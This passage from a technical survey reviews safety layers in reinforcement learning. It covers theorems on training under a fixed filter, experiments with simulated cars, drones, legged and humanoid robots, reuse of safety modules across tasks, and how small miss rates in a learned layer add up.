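This argument holds whichever safe action the layer substitutes. In theory, even a poor substitute doesn't reduce the policy's final performance, because the policy can learn to propose a better safe action itself.

### What the theorem requires

The theorem requires a perfect layer and training episodes that start in the safe set. The transition probabilities, rewards and layer must stay fixed, and the agent must use the same layer after training.

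If the layer lets unsafe actions through, the safety claim fails. If it rejects safe actions, the policy can learn only the best behaviour that the layer allows. For example, a layer that never lets the car go faster than speed 1 makes the trip to cell 9 take nine steps instead of five, however long the policy trains. Oh and colleagues therefore recommend the most permissive available layer that still prevents failures.

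The theorem doesn't cover a layer added after training, because the claim about returns applies only to policies that are nearly optimal in the filtered environment. At the fork, the policy that is optimal without the layer has a value of −10 once the layer is added, although −6.5 is possible.

Oh and colleagues wrote the theorem in response to a common view that strict safety constraints during training interfere with learning and limit final performance. They show that a perfect layer doesn't lower the best possible performance, but they leave the speed of learning to future work.

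### Tests in Safety Gymnasium

Oh and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated two-wheel-drive car on two Safety Gymnasium tasks. In Goal, the car must drive to a fixed target without touching four pillars or crossing a square wall. In Circle, it earns reward for driving fast along a circle inside the wall, which it must not cross.

The experiments tested two versions of the layer. The rollout-based version simulated up to 100 steps of the fallback policy before accepting an action, and the value-based version relied on the learned critic. Soft actor-critic (SAC) trained the task policy with each version in place. The experiments compared these with plain SAC, where episodes ended at a violation, and constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which works with a cost limit. Each method ran with five random seeds and was limited to 100,000 steps on Goal or 150,000 on Circle.

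| Method | Violations during training | Return on Goal | Return on Circle |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC with rollout-based layer | none | similar to plain SAC | highest |
| SAC with value-based layer | some, but fewer than either method without a layer | similar to plain SAC | similar to plain SAC |
| Plain SAC | second most on Goal, most on Circle | similar to the layered methods | below the rollout-based layer |
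| CPO | most on Goal, second most on Circle | much lower within the budget | very little within the budget |

With more training, CPO caught up with the other methods on Goal. On Circle, it matched plain SAC but stayed below the rollout-based layer.

The rollout-based layer also sped up learning on Circle. Oh and colleagues suggest that this is because the task rewards speed near a wall, so an unprotected agent spends much of its training on runs that end in a violation. On Goal, the direct path is often safe, so the layer has less to prevent.

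These results support the theorem, but they omit much of the work needed to make training safe. Training the fallback policy took 2 million steps, 13 to 20 times as many as the task policies took, and the violation counts exclude any failures during that phase. Oh and colleagues also chose the value-based layer's threshold by trying several and keeping the one with the best return and fewest violations. The layer would be more worthwhile if it were used for many tasks, but this experiment used it for one task in each environment.

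### Which action the policy should learn from

After an override, the algorithm could record either the action the policy proposed or the action the agent executed. The right choice depends on the learning algorithm.

On-policy algorithms learn only from the current policy's own choices, so they need the proposed action. In their simplest form, they update the policy by

return × ∇ log π(a | s),

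where the second factor is the direction that makes the recorded action more likely. At (5, 3), the layer turns both possible proposals into braking. Suppose the policy proposes braking with probability 0.1, and the return that follows is always −5. If a single number θ controls this probability through a logistic curve, the second factor is 0.9 for braking and −0.1 for holding speed. With the proposed action in the record, the average update to θ is proportional to

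−5 × ( 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × (−0.1) ) = 0.

This is correct because the proposal doesn't affect what happens. If the record contains the executed action instead, every entry is for braking, and the average becomes −5 × 0.9 = −4.5. The policy would learn to propose braking less often just because every return in this task is negative. Most algorithms first subtract an average return, which removes the error in this example but not in general.

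Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues therefore record the proposed action for on-policy learning. Zhang and colleagues do the same in FAITH, which trains its task policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an on-policy algorithm. PPO compares how likely the recorded action is under the new and old policies, which makes little sense if the old policy didn't choose that action.

Off-policy algorithms can learn from actions the policy did not choose, so they can train on either the action the policy proposed or the one the safety layer executed. Recording only the executed action gives the policy no evidence about the proposals that the layer rejects, so Recovery RL records the proposed action.

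An off-policy algorithm can also store both records. This is consistent if the layer is perfect, because the policy could have proposed the executed action and got the same result. It may not be consistent if the layer would change an action it had already corrected.

### When many proposals have the same result

The policy may learn little even from the right records. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025) study layers that replace an unsafe proposal with the nearest safe action. Many proposals then lead to the same executed action, which they call action aliasing.

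In the temperature example, (2, 1) and (4, 2) both become (0.8, 0.4), so an accurate critic gives them the same value and has a slope of zero along the line between them. If the best action were (0.4, 0.2), which is well within the limit, a policy that proposed (4, 2) would get no signal to move towards it. By the theorem, the best return is still achievable, but an algorithm that follows local slopes may never find the policy that achieves it. Filtering can harm learning in this way, as the older objection claims.

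Markgraf and colleagues compare two ways of training with such a layer. One treats the layer as part of the environment, as Oh and colleagues do. The other treats it as the last stage of the policy and calculates how the executed action changes with the proposal. For the temperature example, that calculation uses the matrix

[ 0.2 −0.4 ]
[ −0.4 0.8 ].

The layer makes its corrections along the direction (1, 0.5), and multiplying this matrix by that direction gives zero. The policy therefore gets no signal in that direction, however inaccurate the critic is. If the layer is part of the environment, an imperfect critic may still have some slope in that direction, and learning can continue.

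Both approaches have the same best possible return, but they can learn differently. Markgraf and colleagues tested them on a pendulum, a quadrotor, a navigation task and building energy management. With TD3, an algorithm whose policy outputs a single action in each state, treating the layer as part of the environment usually worked better on the harder tasks, and several runs of the other approach failed to converge. With A2C, whose policy samples its actions and whose critic evaluates only states, the two approaches produce identical updates.

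The usual remedy is to penalise the size of the correction, so that the policy learns from

r − w‖a − φ(s, a)‖².

With w = 1, the penalty is 1.8 for proposing (2, 1) and 12.8 for proposing (4, 2), so it now pushes the policy toward the milder proposal.

Unlike a penalty on risk, a penalty on the layer's corrections doesn't have to change the best behaviour. The policy can produce any safe behaviour without penalty by proposing the actions directly, because a perfect layer doesn't change safe actions. In practice, a policy that explores at random near the limit will sometimes propose unsafe actions, so the penalty can push it further from the limit than necessary. This may be why the penalty slightly reduced A2C's performance on the navigation task, where the best route runs close to obstacles. The penalty helped A2C considerably on the pendulum and the quadrotor.

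With similar remedies, building the layer into the policy performed as well as or better than treating it as part of the environment with TD3, but it took 3 to 12 times as long to compute. The second approach is therefore a sensible default.

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), also found that a penalty for interventions improved training. In its experiments with a pendulum and a quadrotor, replacing unsafe actions worked best on average across five learning algorithms, although it is simpler than moving them to the nearest safe action.

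### Training a drone under a safety layer

Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues measured the effects of training with a layer in place. Their layer, which is not learned, uses a model of a small drone to plan 20 steps ahead and makes the smallest correction that keeps the drone within its limits. The task was to fly a figure-eight whose outer edges lay slightly outside the permitted area, so following the path exactly would break a limit.

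They changed training in three ways. The layer corrected the drone's actions, the reward included a penalty for corrections, and every episode started from a state the layer could keep safe. They trained each version of the policy five times with PPO and tested it from 100 starting points. A perfect flight would score 250.

| Training | Return with layer | Return without layer | Jerkiness with layer | Training steps with a violation |
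|---|---|---|---|---|
| No layer or penalty | 200 | 222 | 16.4 | 83% |
| No layer, small penalty for violations | 210 | 222 | 4.7 | 67% |
| Layer, correction weight 1 | 214 | 31 | 7.5 | 0.2% |
| Layer, correction weight 10 | 211 | 211 | 3.8 | 0.2% |

The jerkiness measure adds up how quickly the control inputs changed during the flight. Adding the layer to the unpenalised policy after training reduced its return by about 10% and produced the jerkiest flights. A small penalty for violations during ordinary training removed most of this problem. Training with the layer improved the return by another 2%, which is small compared with the variation between flights. Its main benefit was almost eliminating violations during training. A few remained because the researchers had softened the limits so that the layer could always find a solution.

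The policy trained with a correction weight of 1 relied heavily on the layer, and its return fell from 214 to 31 when the layer was removed. A weight of 10 prevented such a large drop, but all the policies still broke the limits when they flew without the layer. This illustrates why the theorem requires the same layer to stay in place after training.

With all three changes, each training step took about five times as long in this simulation, but the policy reached a return of 200 in 2.5 times fewer steps than one trained without any of them. The changes are therefore worthwhile when each step takes place on a real machine or in a slow simulator.

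The researchers then trained new policies in a more detailed simulation and flew each one five times on a real drone. The best policy trained with the layer scored 316 out of 375, compared with 264 for the policy trained without a layer or a penalty for violations. A policy trained with the penalty scored 312 and flew more smoothly than the best one. This again suggests that training with the layer matters more for safety during training than for the final score.

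### Playing against an opponent

In a competitive game, what is safe and what earns reward both depend on the other player. Wu and colleagues extend the theorem to this case with a method called Safety to Competence. Each robot's layer is first trained against a simulated adversary, then stays in place while the robots learn to play and during real games.

The theorem states that a Nash equilibrium of the game with perfect layers is also a Nash equilibrium of the original game if both players use only safe policies. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a player in the original game could gain by switching to another safe policy. A perfect layer would not change that policy's actions, so the player could make the same gain in the game with layers, and the original strategies would not have been an equilibrium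 there.

The theorem covers only safe opponents. A perfect layer in this setting keeps its robot safe whatever the opponent does, but it doesn't stop a reckless opponent from winning. For example, an opponent willing to risk a collision might force the robot to retreat and then run past it.

Wu and colleagues tested the method in a simulated race between two four-legged robots. The layer and the task policy each receive 62 numbers describing the two robots and control 12 leg joints. In about a third of the parallel training games, a robot could face an earlier version of a policy, which discourages tactics that work against only one opponent.

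The researchers also tested a version of the game in which one robot attacks and the other defends. The table shows how often each method won against the others, before and after they added the layer to policies trained without it.

| Training method | Wins in the race | Wins in the attack-and-defence game |
|---|---|---|
| Episode ends at a violation | 56.0%, then 51.3% with the layer | 68.1%, then 46.0% with the layer |
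| Fixed penalty | 52.8%, then 53.5% | 51.4%, then 41.6% |
| CPO | 37.6%, then 40.5% | 22.3%, then 30.6% |
| Adaptive penalty | 37.2%, then 44.6% | 63.0%, then 49.5% |
| Safety to Competence | 76.5% | 77.5% |

In the race, adding the layer late had little effect on wins. In the attack-and-defence game, it lowered the win rate for three of the four methods, including the two strongest. Policies with a late layer also avoided violations in only 69% to 77% of those games, compared with 88% for Safety to Competence. The layer was the same, so the difference comes from the task policies. A policy that has trained with an imperfect layer probably learns to avoid situations that the layer handles badly, because a violation loses the game.

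A policy's exploitability is how much worse it does against its strongest opponent than an equilibrium policy would. In the race, Wu and colleagues estimated this using the strongest opponent among all the trained policies. That opponent's share of wins exceeded its share of losses by 11 percentage points against Safety to Competence, and by 54 to 75 points against the other methods. The candidate opponents included policies without a layer, so the result goes beyond the safe opponents that the theorem covers. The estimate is only a lower bound, because the researchers did not train any opponent specifically to beat the finished policies.

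Finally, a real robot played against a person, ten rounds as attacker and ten as defender. As attacker, the robot trained with Safety to Competence scored in 7 rounds and avoided violations in 8. The best alternative, trained with episodes that ended at a violation, scored in 5 and avoided violations in 6. As defender, the robot trained with Safety to Competence held out in 7 rounds and avoided violations in 9, while the same alternative held out in 6 and avoided violations in 8.

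These differences are too small to establish a ranking from ten rounds. The robot trained with CPO had no violations as the defender, but only because it moved passively across the field, and it never stopped the attacker.

### Learning the layer and the policy together

FAITH doesn't wait for a finished layer. Zhang and colleagues train the safety critic, a fallback policy, a correction network and the task policy in the same process. The correction network changes a proposal a into an action a′ and learns to minimise

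‖a′ − a‖² + λ max(0, δ − Q(s, a′)).

Here Q is the critic's estimate of the safety margin, which is high for safe actions, and δ is the smallest margin the designer will accept. The first term keeps corrections small, and the second penalises actions without enough margin. The weight λ grows during training until the second term outweighs the first. If no action has enough margin, the formula favours the action with the least predicted harm.

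The task policy learns only from the task's reward, in the environment as modified by the layer. The critic learns from a large store of old records, which includes failures even when the improving policy no longer causes them. On some runs the fallback policy acts, which gives the critic data on safe responses. The task policy doesn't learn from those runs because it didn't choose the actions.

Zhang and colleagues' proof that the method can reach the best safe return applies only to a perfect, fixed layer, and this approach does not meet those conditions. The correction network barely changes the agent's actions at first, so the agent has little protection early in training. The layer also keeps changing, although Zhang and colleagues hold it fixed during each update of the task policy.

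They tested the parts of the method on two simple tasks, with three seeds each. In one, an object accelerates along a line and must stay within 1 unit of the centre, although the reward draws it to a distance of 2. The other is a version of the Circle task. The safety figures count only episodes that started from states where failure was avoidable.

| Version | Line: return | Line: safe episodes | Circle: return | Circle: safe episodes |
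|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer and policy learned together | −220.6 | 100% | 19.2 | 100% |
| Finished layer, new policy trained beneath it | −221.1 | 99.98% | 18.5 | 100% |
| Policy trained without the layer's effects | −230.5 | 97.5% | 9.0 | 98.4% |

FAITH came close to the −219.4 that the best possible safe controller scores on the line task. Training a new policy with the finished layer in place worked almost as well, which suggests that the policy needs to train with a layer but the two don't need to be learned together. When the policy didn't learn from the layer's effects, it lost more than half of its return on Circle.

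The largest test used a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints, which had to walk at a commanded velocity while keeping its whole body out of areas that represented people. FAITH was safe in 99.95% of 4,096 episodes (about two failures), compared with 80% for an unprotected policy, and achieved 97% of that policy's return.

The comparison layer, which Zhang and colleagues based on a simplified model of the robot, did almost as well, although they attached it to a walking policy that was already trained. At one setting, it had about 12 failures and the same return as FAITH. This layer corrected the velocity command instead of the joint movements. The walking policy had already learned to follow velocity commands, so it could follow the corrected ones without further training.

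When the researchers pushed the robot at the start of each episode, FAITH was safe in 85.5% of episodes and the best setting of the simpler layer was safe in 84.5%. With FAITH, the robot's falls kept it away from the protected area but also lowered the return to 80, compared with 116.

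## Reusing one safety layer for different tasks

A perfect safety layer would work for every task in an environment, because its definition doesn't depend on the reward. A learned layer is an approximation trained on data from particular agents doing particular tasks, so it may not work when the task changes. Few researchers have tested this directly.

### When reuse is justified

An existing safety layer should work on a new task if actions still have the same effects, the same states still count as failures, and the layer's training data cover the new task's states and actions, though each condition can easily fail to hold.

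Suppose the car's new task is to deliver a heavy load, so the brakes need two steps to reduce its speed by one unit. The old layer still lets the car leave cell 3 at speed 3, because an empty car could stop at cell 9. The layer starts braking at cell 6, but the loaded car reaches cell 9 at speed 3 and crashes one step later.

*AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the failure states change. A robot arm sweeps clutter from a table and must keep objects out of one region. Later, its owner wants it to collect objects in that region and keep them out of a different one. The old safety layer now blocks sweeps the owner wants and allows sweeps the owner has forbidden.

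Gaps in coverage are harder to notice. The trained policy that stops at cell 6 never drives faster than speed 2, so a critic that learned only from its runs has no data on speed 3. If the next task is to reach cell 9 quickly, the agent will soon propose speed 3, and the critic's score for that action will be a guess. Srinivasan and colleagues explicitly assume coverage in their safety proof for SQRL but don't rely on it in their experiments, and they list unfamiliar states and actions as a subject for further work.

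A layer's inputs must also represent danger in the same way on both tasks. If a robot's sensors report hazards and buttons through the same channel, a layer that learned to avoid everything on that channel will also keep the robot away from the buttons.

### Penalising departures from a safe agent

Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright (2020), in *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)*, tested reuse with a penalty. They train one agent only to avoid side effects, meaning unwanted changes to its surroundings, and a second agent to do the task. The task agent minimises

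task loss + β D(π_task, π_safe),

where D measures how far apart the two agents' action probabilities are, and β sets the strength of the penalty. One of their two measures is the Jensen–Shannon distance. If p and q are the two sets of probabilities and m is their average, it is

D = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m),

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Suppose there are two actions, and the task agent chooses the first with probability 0.9 and the safe agent with probability 0.1. The distance is then 0.37. It is 0 if the agents behave identically and never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69. With the paper's β of 0.01, a task agent that always does what the safe agent never does adds only 0.007 to its loss. This makes training stable, but it also means that a large enough reward can outweigh any objection from the safe agent.

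The test environments come from SafeLife, a set of grid puzzles that use the rules of Conway's Game of Life. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are alive, and a live cell dies if it has fewer than two or more than three live neighbours. The agent removes unwanted red cells in the prune task and creates new patterns on blue squares in the append task. Damage to other patterns counts as a side effect, and it can spread because every cell depends on its neighbours. In "still" levels nothing changes unless the agent acts, while in "dynamic" levels patterns also change by themselves.

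Miret and colleagues trained safe agents on the two still tasks, froze them, and used them to regularise new task agents, which needed no side-effect signal of their own. For the dynamic levels they chose the most distant transfer, so the safe agent from prune-still guided an agent on append-dynamic, and the one from append-still guided an agent on prune-dynamic.

On the still tasks, the reused safe agents worked about as well as safe agents that learned alongside the task agent. On prune-dynamic, an agent trained with an ordinary side-effect penalty did little damage but never learned the task, whereas every agent paired with a safe agent learned it. On append-dynamic, the reused safe agents did no better than the agent with the ordinary penalty, and safe agents trained from scratch led to faster solutions.

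The comparison isn't exact, because the runs with a reused safe agent used a penalty weight of 0.005 instead of 0.01. Miret and colleagues also chose the settings that they judged best balanced performance and side effects.

A bigger uncertainty is what the safe agent had learned. In a still level, an agent that does nothing has no side effects, so a safe agent could score perfectly by standing idle. Its influence would then only make the task agent do less, which transfers to any task but involves no knowledge of what is fragile. Comparing the reused safe agents with a companion that always stands still would have shown whether they had learned more than to stay idle.

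### A hazard module that takes over the controls

SARL affects only training, so nothing blocks a harmful action afterwards. Grbic and Risi (2021), in *Safer Reinforcement Learning through Transferable Instinct Networks*, reused a module that changes actions as the agent takes them. The "instinct" network sees the state and the task policy's proposal a_task. It produces an action of its own, a_inst, and a number m between 0 and 1. The agent executes

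m a_task + (1 − m) a_inst.

With m = 1 the task policy has full control, and with m = 0 the instinct does.

The environment is a modified version of Safety Gym, where the agent is a dot that moves around a plane and should stay out of circular hazard zones. Grbic and Risi first train a policy to reach a goal with no hazards present. They then freeze this policy, add 24 hazards in its way and train the instinct with the reward

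(1 − 100h) × m × r × 15,

where h is 1 inside a hazard and 0 elsewhere, and r is the progress towards the goal in that step. If the policy has full control and moves 0.01 closer to the goal, the instinct earns 0.15 outside a hazard and −14.85 inside one. Lowering m shrinks its reward, which discourages needless intervention.

This formula ties the module to the original task, because its reward includes progress towards the goal. Oddly, it also gives a reward of +14.85 for moving 0.01 away from the goal inside a hazard, because two negative factors multiply. The frozen policy rarely moves away from the goal, so this may not have mattered much. A cleaner design would subtract a fixed penalty for each step in a hazard.

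The researchers then froze the instinct and combined it with an untrained policy on two new tasks. In Buttons, the agent had to press the correct one of four buttons among eight randomly placed hazards. In Push, it had to cross a grid of 20 hazards and push a box to a target. They compared this combination with a policy that learned from scratch and with one that had already learned to reach goals among hazards but had no separate module.

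On Buttons, the agent with the instinct had a median of 608 collisions over ten training runs of about 64 million steps each, or roughly one collision per 100,000 steps. Both comparison policies collided far more often, but the pre-trained one collided much less than the one that started from scratch, so an ordinary policy also carries over some knowledge of hazards. The instinct made the agent move more carefully, which slightly lowered its reward on Buttons. On Push, the median reward was similar for all three.

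This experiment is the best direct evidence for reuse here, because the task reward and the task policy were both new and the module could overrule the policy. But its design also made reuse easy. The agent had a separate set of sensors for hazards, and Grbic and Risi assumed that hazards would look the same in every task. On Push, they kept the hazards away from the box because pushing a box around them proved extremely difficult. The experiment therefore did not test reuse when the task changes how the agent must avoid danger, for example because a heavy box makes turning slower.

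### Harder versions of the same task

SQRL's tests reused a safety critic on harder tasks for the same robot. A simulated four-legged robot learned to run at 0.3 metres per second and then had to learn to run at 0.4. A simulated hand learned to rotate a cube by 90 degrees and then had to rotate it by 135. The third environment was the navigation task with the bridge between two lava pits.

With the critic, the agent fell into the lava in only about 1% of cases while learning to navigate. The four-legged robot fell about 5% of the time during learning, and a robot that went through the same two phases without a critic fell about three times as often. The hand dropped the cube less often with SQRL than with any other method, but it didn't learn the new turn as well as the hand without a critic.

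Srinivasan and colleagues describe the critic as overly cautious on the cube task, which one would expect given the gaps in its pre-training data. Turning the cube further requires movements that were rare or absent in that data, and the hand can't learn them if the critic rates them as risky.

In another version of the running task, Srinivasan and colleagues increased the friction of the robot's feet by 25% and reported that the method still worked. A layer can therefore tolerate a modest change in dynamics, although more friction may be easier to handle than less.

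All these tests transferred the pre-trained policy to the new task along with the critic, and SQRL's policy had already adapted to the critic's limits. Part of the benefit may therefore come from starting with a safer policy. Pairing the old critic with an untrained policy, as Grbic and Risi did with their module, would show how much protection the critic provides by itself.

### Which papers tested reuse

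Researchers often call a safety layer task-agnostic because of how they trained it, without testing it on a second task. The table lists the experiments that come closest to testing whether a layer can be reused across tasks.

| Work | What the researchers reused | What was new | Was the task's reward new? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miret and colleagues | safe agent | prune or append task, dynamic levels | yes | mostly as good as a new safe agent |
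| Grbic and Risi | hazard module | Buttons and Push, untrained policy | yes | far fewer collisions |
| Srinivasan and colleagues | critic and policy | faster running, larger turn | yes, but a harder version of the old task | fewer failures, worse performance with the cube |
| Mani and colleagues | steps-to-cost model | driving to a goal instead of pressing buttons | yes | faster learning, lower final performance if frozen |
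| Nakamura and colleagues | latent-space layer | different policies for picking up a bag | no | fewer spills |
| Saunders and colleagues | Pong Blocker | agents with other designs and histories | no | no catastrophes |
| Bethell and colleagues | ADVICE layer | different layout of obstacles | no | fewer than half as many violations |

Of the four works that changed the reward, two used components that cannot block an action: SARL's penalty and the steps-to-cost model. SQRL transferred the policy along with the critic. Only one experiment used a frozen layer to control an untrained policy on tasks with a new reward, and it covered two tasks with a simple simulated agent.

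The table omits AdvEx-RL. Rahman and colleagues say that it can protect any task policy, but none of the five questions their experiments address concerns a second task. The questions cover robustness, task performance, the fallback policy's contribution, deadlocks and how well people understand the agent. The fallback policy's coverage may also depend on the task policy whose runs it was trained on.

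Oh and colleagues' two tasks, Goal and Circle, were poorly suited to testing reuse, because a layer that learned only from failures in Circle would not have learned to keep the car away from the pillars in Goal.

### Whether safety generalises less well than skill

Engineers increasingly want a single agent that can do tasks it has never practised. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) report in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* that such agents often remain competent on new tasks but stop being safe. They argue that this failure is partly inherent in the problem, because the safe way to do a task depends on the task in a more complicated way than the fastest way does.

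Suppose a drone must fly to a point behind a large block. If the target moves from just left of the block's centre to just right of it, the direct heading hardly changes, but the shortest safe route switches from one side of the block to the other. A network that has learned safe routes to a few targets may guess the wrong route to targets in between.

Slutzky and colleagues make this precise with the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which a function magnifies a change in its input. If a small change in the task can greatly change the right controller, examples from some tasks are a poor guide to others. They study a linear system,

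x′ = Ax + Bu + Dw,

where x is the deviation from a desired state, u is the action and w is a disturbance. The reward at each step is −xᵀQx − uᵀRu. The matrix Q sets how much each deviation matters, so it defines the task, while R sets the cost of acting. K(Q) is the matrix that turns the deviation into the best action for task Q. The ordinary controller maximises expected reward, and the safe one maximises the reward under the worst disturbance of limited total size. Under some technical conditions, they prove that

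Lip(K_safe) ≥ α³ / ( ‖A‖ (2 + 4‖B‖² ‖R⁻¹‖) ) × Lip(K_ordinary).

Here ‖A‖ is the most that A can stretch a vector, and α, which is at most 1, measures how well the strongest effects of the matrices line up.

With α, ‖B‖ and ‖R⁻¹‖ all equal to 1, the factor is 1/(6‖A‖). It is about 17 for ‖A‖ = 0.01 and 1.7 for ‖A‖ = 0.1, but only 0.67 for ‖A‖ = 0.25. In this case, the theorem requires ‖A‖ to be below about 0.26. The factor is therefore large only for systems that almost return to rest by themselves, where the ordinary controller has little to do in any task. Slutzky and colleagues acknowledge that the factor can be less than one. When they estimated the two constants numerically, the safe controller's constant was consistently larger, even where the theorem's conditions failed.

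Their experiments compare networks that imitate a safe teacher with networks that imitate one that ignores safety. One task was to fly a simulated quadcopter to a given position, either around forbidden cubes or against a disturbing force. Another was to enter and edit customer records in a simulated web browser. In the browser task, a small language model, LLaMA-3.2-1B, imitated GPT-5.2, which had safety instructions in one condition and none in the other. For example, a safe agent had to tell the user before saving personal information and warn about invalid email addresses. The table gives the imitation errors, which are comparable only within a row.

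| Setting | Training tasks: safe teacher | Training tasks: ordinary teacher | New tasks: safe teacher | New tasks: ordinary teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system, finite data | 2.16 | 1.36 | 4,018 | 33.8 |
| Quadcopter, forbidden cubes | 0.61 | 0.33 | 144.7 | 24.8 |
| Quadcopter, disturbing force | 0.71 | 0.33 | 194.2 | 24.8 |
| Language model, customer records | 16.5 | 15.8 | 25.9 | 16.9 |

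On new tasks, the error with the safe teacher was about six to eight times as large for the quadcopter and 1.5 times as large for the language model. The pattern is consistent across very different agents. But imitation error measures the difference between two outputs, not crashes or broken rules. A drone that passes a block at twice the teacher's distance has a large error but is safe. Slutzky and colleagues chose this measure because safety requirements change the reward an agent can earn, so comparing rewards could mislead. It would have been useful to report the number of safety violations as well.

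### What this means for a separate layer

The agents in these experiments learned the task and safety together. Each network received a description of the task and had to produce an action that was both useful and safe. A separate safety layer doesn't receive the task. The set of safe actions in a given state stays the same across tasks, as it did for the car's two tasks, even when the safe route depends sharply on the task.

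The quadcopter with forbidden cubes fits this description well, because the cubes stayed in place while the target moved. A layer that had learned to avoid the cubes could in principle protect the drone on its way to any target. In this respect, the results favour separate layers, because the task policy itself no longer needs to generalise safely.

Even a perfect safety layer doesn't remove this difficulty. The best policy beneath it still has to behave like the best safe policy, which depends on the task in a way that was hard for the networks to learn. If the drone's task policy proposes the direct route to a new target, the drone may get stuck at the block, like the robot at the bridge, until the policy has trained with the layer on the new task.

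The theorem has little bearing on task-agnostic layers, because its notion of safety depends on the task. Its safe controller protects the *reward* against disturbances, and the reward is different for every Q, so a layer designed without the reward could not provide this protection. The same is true of the quadcopter in the disturbing force, whose safe teacher maximised the worst-case reward.

Deciding whether a real danger belongs to the environment or the task sometimes takes judgement. Keeping a drone out of a building is the same requirement on every flight. But how gently a robot must handle an object depends on whether it is packing eggs or bricks, and a safety layer strict enough for eggs would make packing bricks needlessly slow.

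### Changing the failure set while the agent runs

One answer is to make the failure set an input to the layer. On the track, if the failure begins at cell c instead of cell 10, a new speed v′ is safe when

x + v′(v′ + 1)/2 ≤ c − 1.

A layer that contains this formula needs only the new value of c. Engineers have long used a similar approach for forbidden regions they can describe with a few numbers, such as the centre and radius of a circle.

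AnySafe extends the idea to failures that a user specifies with a picture. It builds on Nakamura and colleagues' latent-space layer, which plans inside a learned world model and normally has one fixed classifier for failure. Agrawal and colleagues replace the classifier with a measure of similarity. A network called the projector turns the present situation and the user's picture into two vectors, and the margin to failure is

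ℓ = −(cosine similarity of the two vectors).

The situation counts as a failure if ℓ is at or below a threshold δ. With δ = −0.8, for example, a situation whose similarity to the picture is 0.9 is a failure, and one with a similarity of 0.5 is not.

To choose δ, the designer collects N pairs of images that a person considers similar, computes ℓ for each, and sorts the values from smallest to largest. δ is the value at position (1 − α)(N + 1), rounded up, where α is the acceptable share of misses. With 19 pairs and α = 0.1, this is the 18th smallest value. This method, called conformal prediction, guarantees that on average at least 90% of new similar pairs will have ℓ at or below δ, if they come from the same distribution as the first 19.

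The layer must also detect situations in which the failure in the user's picture can no longer be avoided. During training, the algorithm picks random images from the world model's dataset, treats each as a possible failure, and learns a value function and a fallback policy that take the image as an extra input. When the robot is running, the layer switches to the fallback policy in the same way as Nakamura and colleagues' layer, but it uses the values for the user's picture and δ as the threshold.

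Agrawal and colleagues tested the method on a simulated vehicle and on a real robot arm that swept objects across a table. They report that it performed about as well as layers trained for a single constraint and also handled constraints those layers could not represent. They could also control how close the robot came to the forbidden situation by changing δ, without retraining the layer.

The guarantee covers only recognizing failures, not predicting them. For prediction, Agrawal and colleagues apply the same threshold to the learned value function and assume that its errors are small. A user's picture works only if the projector retains the relevant detail. A projector that has learned to compare object positions may treat an intact plate and a cracked one in the same place as alike. AnySafe relaxes the requirement that failures stay the same across tasks, but the dynamics must still stay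 the same, and the world model needs enough data about the new situations.

### Certifying the policy instead of filtering it

An agent that adapts to a second task may also forget how to be safe on the first. A safety layer that stays in place can hide this forgetting, because it blocks the unsafe actions that the policy has started to propose again. *SAFEADAPT* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) instead prevents the forgetting and uses no safety layer while the agent runs.

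Their method starts with a policy that is already safe on the first task, and with a function that labels an action unsafe if it could lead to a failure state in the next step. The algorithm lists every state that has at least one unsafe action. It then looks for the largest box around the policy's parameters,

θ_old − w ≤ θ ≤ θ_old + w,

such that every policy in the box prefers a safe action in all the listed states. Here w contains a separate width for each parameter. After each learning step on the second task, the algorithm moves any parameter that has left the box back to the nearest edge.

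The check tests whether the safe actions have enough total probability to guarantee that the most likely action is safe. If a state has three safe actions with a total probability above ¾, at least one of them has a probability above ¼, while all the unsafe actions together have less than ¼. With k safe actions, the total must exceed k/(k + 1). The algorithm computes a lower bound on this total across the whole box, so the certificate covers every policy the agent could reach during training.

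Anisimov and colleagues tested the method on small grids. In Frozen Lake, an agent crosses ice with holes in it, and the holes are in different places in the second task. The table shows averages over ten runs after the agent had adapted to the second task. Elastic weight consolidation is a standard method that discourages but does not forbid changes to important parameters.

| Method | Safe episodes on the first task | Reward on the first task | Success on the second task |
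|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary further training | 10% | 0.00 | 100% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 60% | 0.30 | 100% |
| SafeAdapt | 100% | 0.90 | 100% |

In a second game, where the agent collects apples and must avoid poisoned ones, all three methods produced only safe episodes on the first task, but only SafeAdapt preferred a safe action in every listed state. The other two did so in 93% of them. On Frozen Lake grids of up to 8 × 8 cells, SafeAdapt stayed safe on the first task, though its performance on the second task dropped modestly at the largest grid size.

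The certificate does not cover safety on the new task. While the agent learns where the new holes are, it can fall into them as often as an unprotected agent would. A safety layer for the new task could reduce those falls, so the two approaches can complement each other. The method also requires a finite list of states, and the box may not contain a policy that does the second task well.

The method's labels, like ADVICE's, cover only the next step, so holding speed at (5, 3) on the track would count as safe. At (8, 3) no action is safe, which breaks one of the method's assumptions. An engineer would first have to label the states where failure is unavoidable as failures, which requires the same calculation as building a safety layer.

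## How a learned safety layer fails

A learned safety layer can fail even if the task, the environment and the definition of failure stay the same. The simplest reason is that no learned detector is perfect, and small error rates add up over many decisions.

### Rare misses add up

Suppose a layer lets each unsafe proposal through with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of at least one miss in n unsafe proposals is

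1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a safety layer has a 0.1% chance of letting each unsafe proposal through, independently of the others, the chance that it lets at least one through is about 1% after 10 unsafe proposals, 10% after 100 and 63% after 1,000. To keep that chance at 1% over 1,000 unsafe proposals, the layer could let through only about one in 100,000.

Only unsafe proposals count towards n, so a task policy that rarely proposes anything dangerous gives the layer fewer chances to fail. The independence assumption is unrealistic, because a trained network gives the same score whenever the same state and action recur. If it misses a fatal action once, it will miss that action every time the state recurs.

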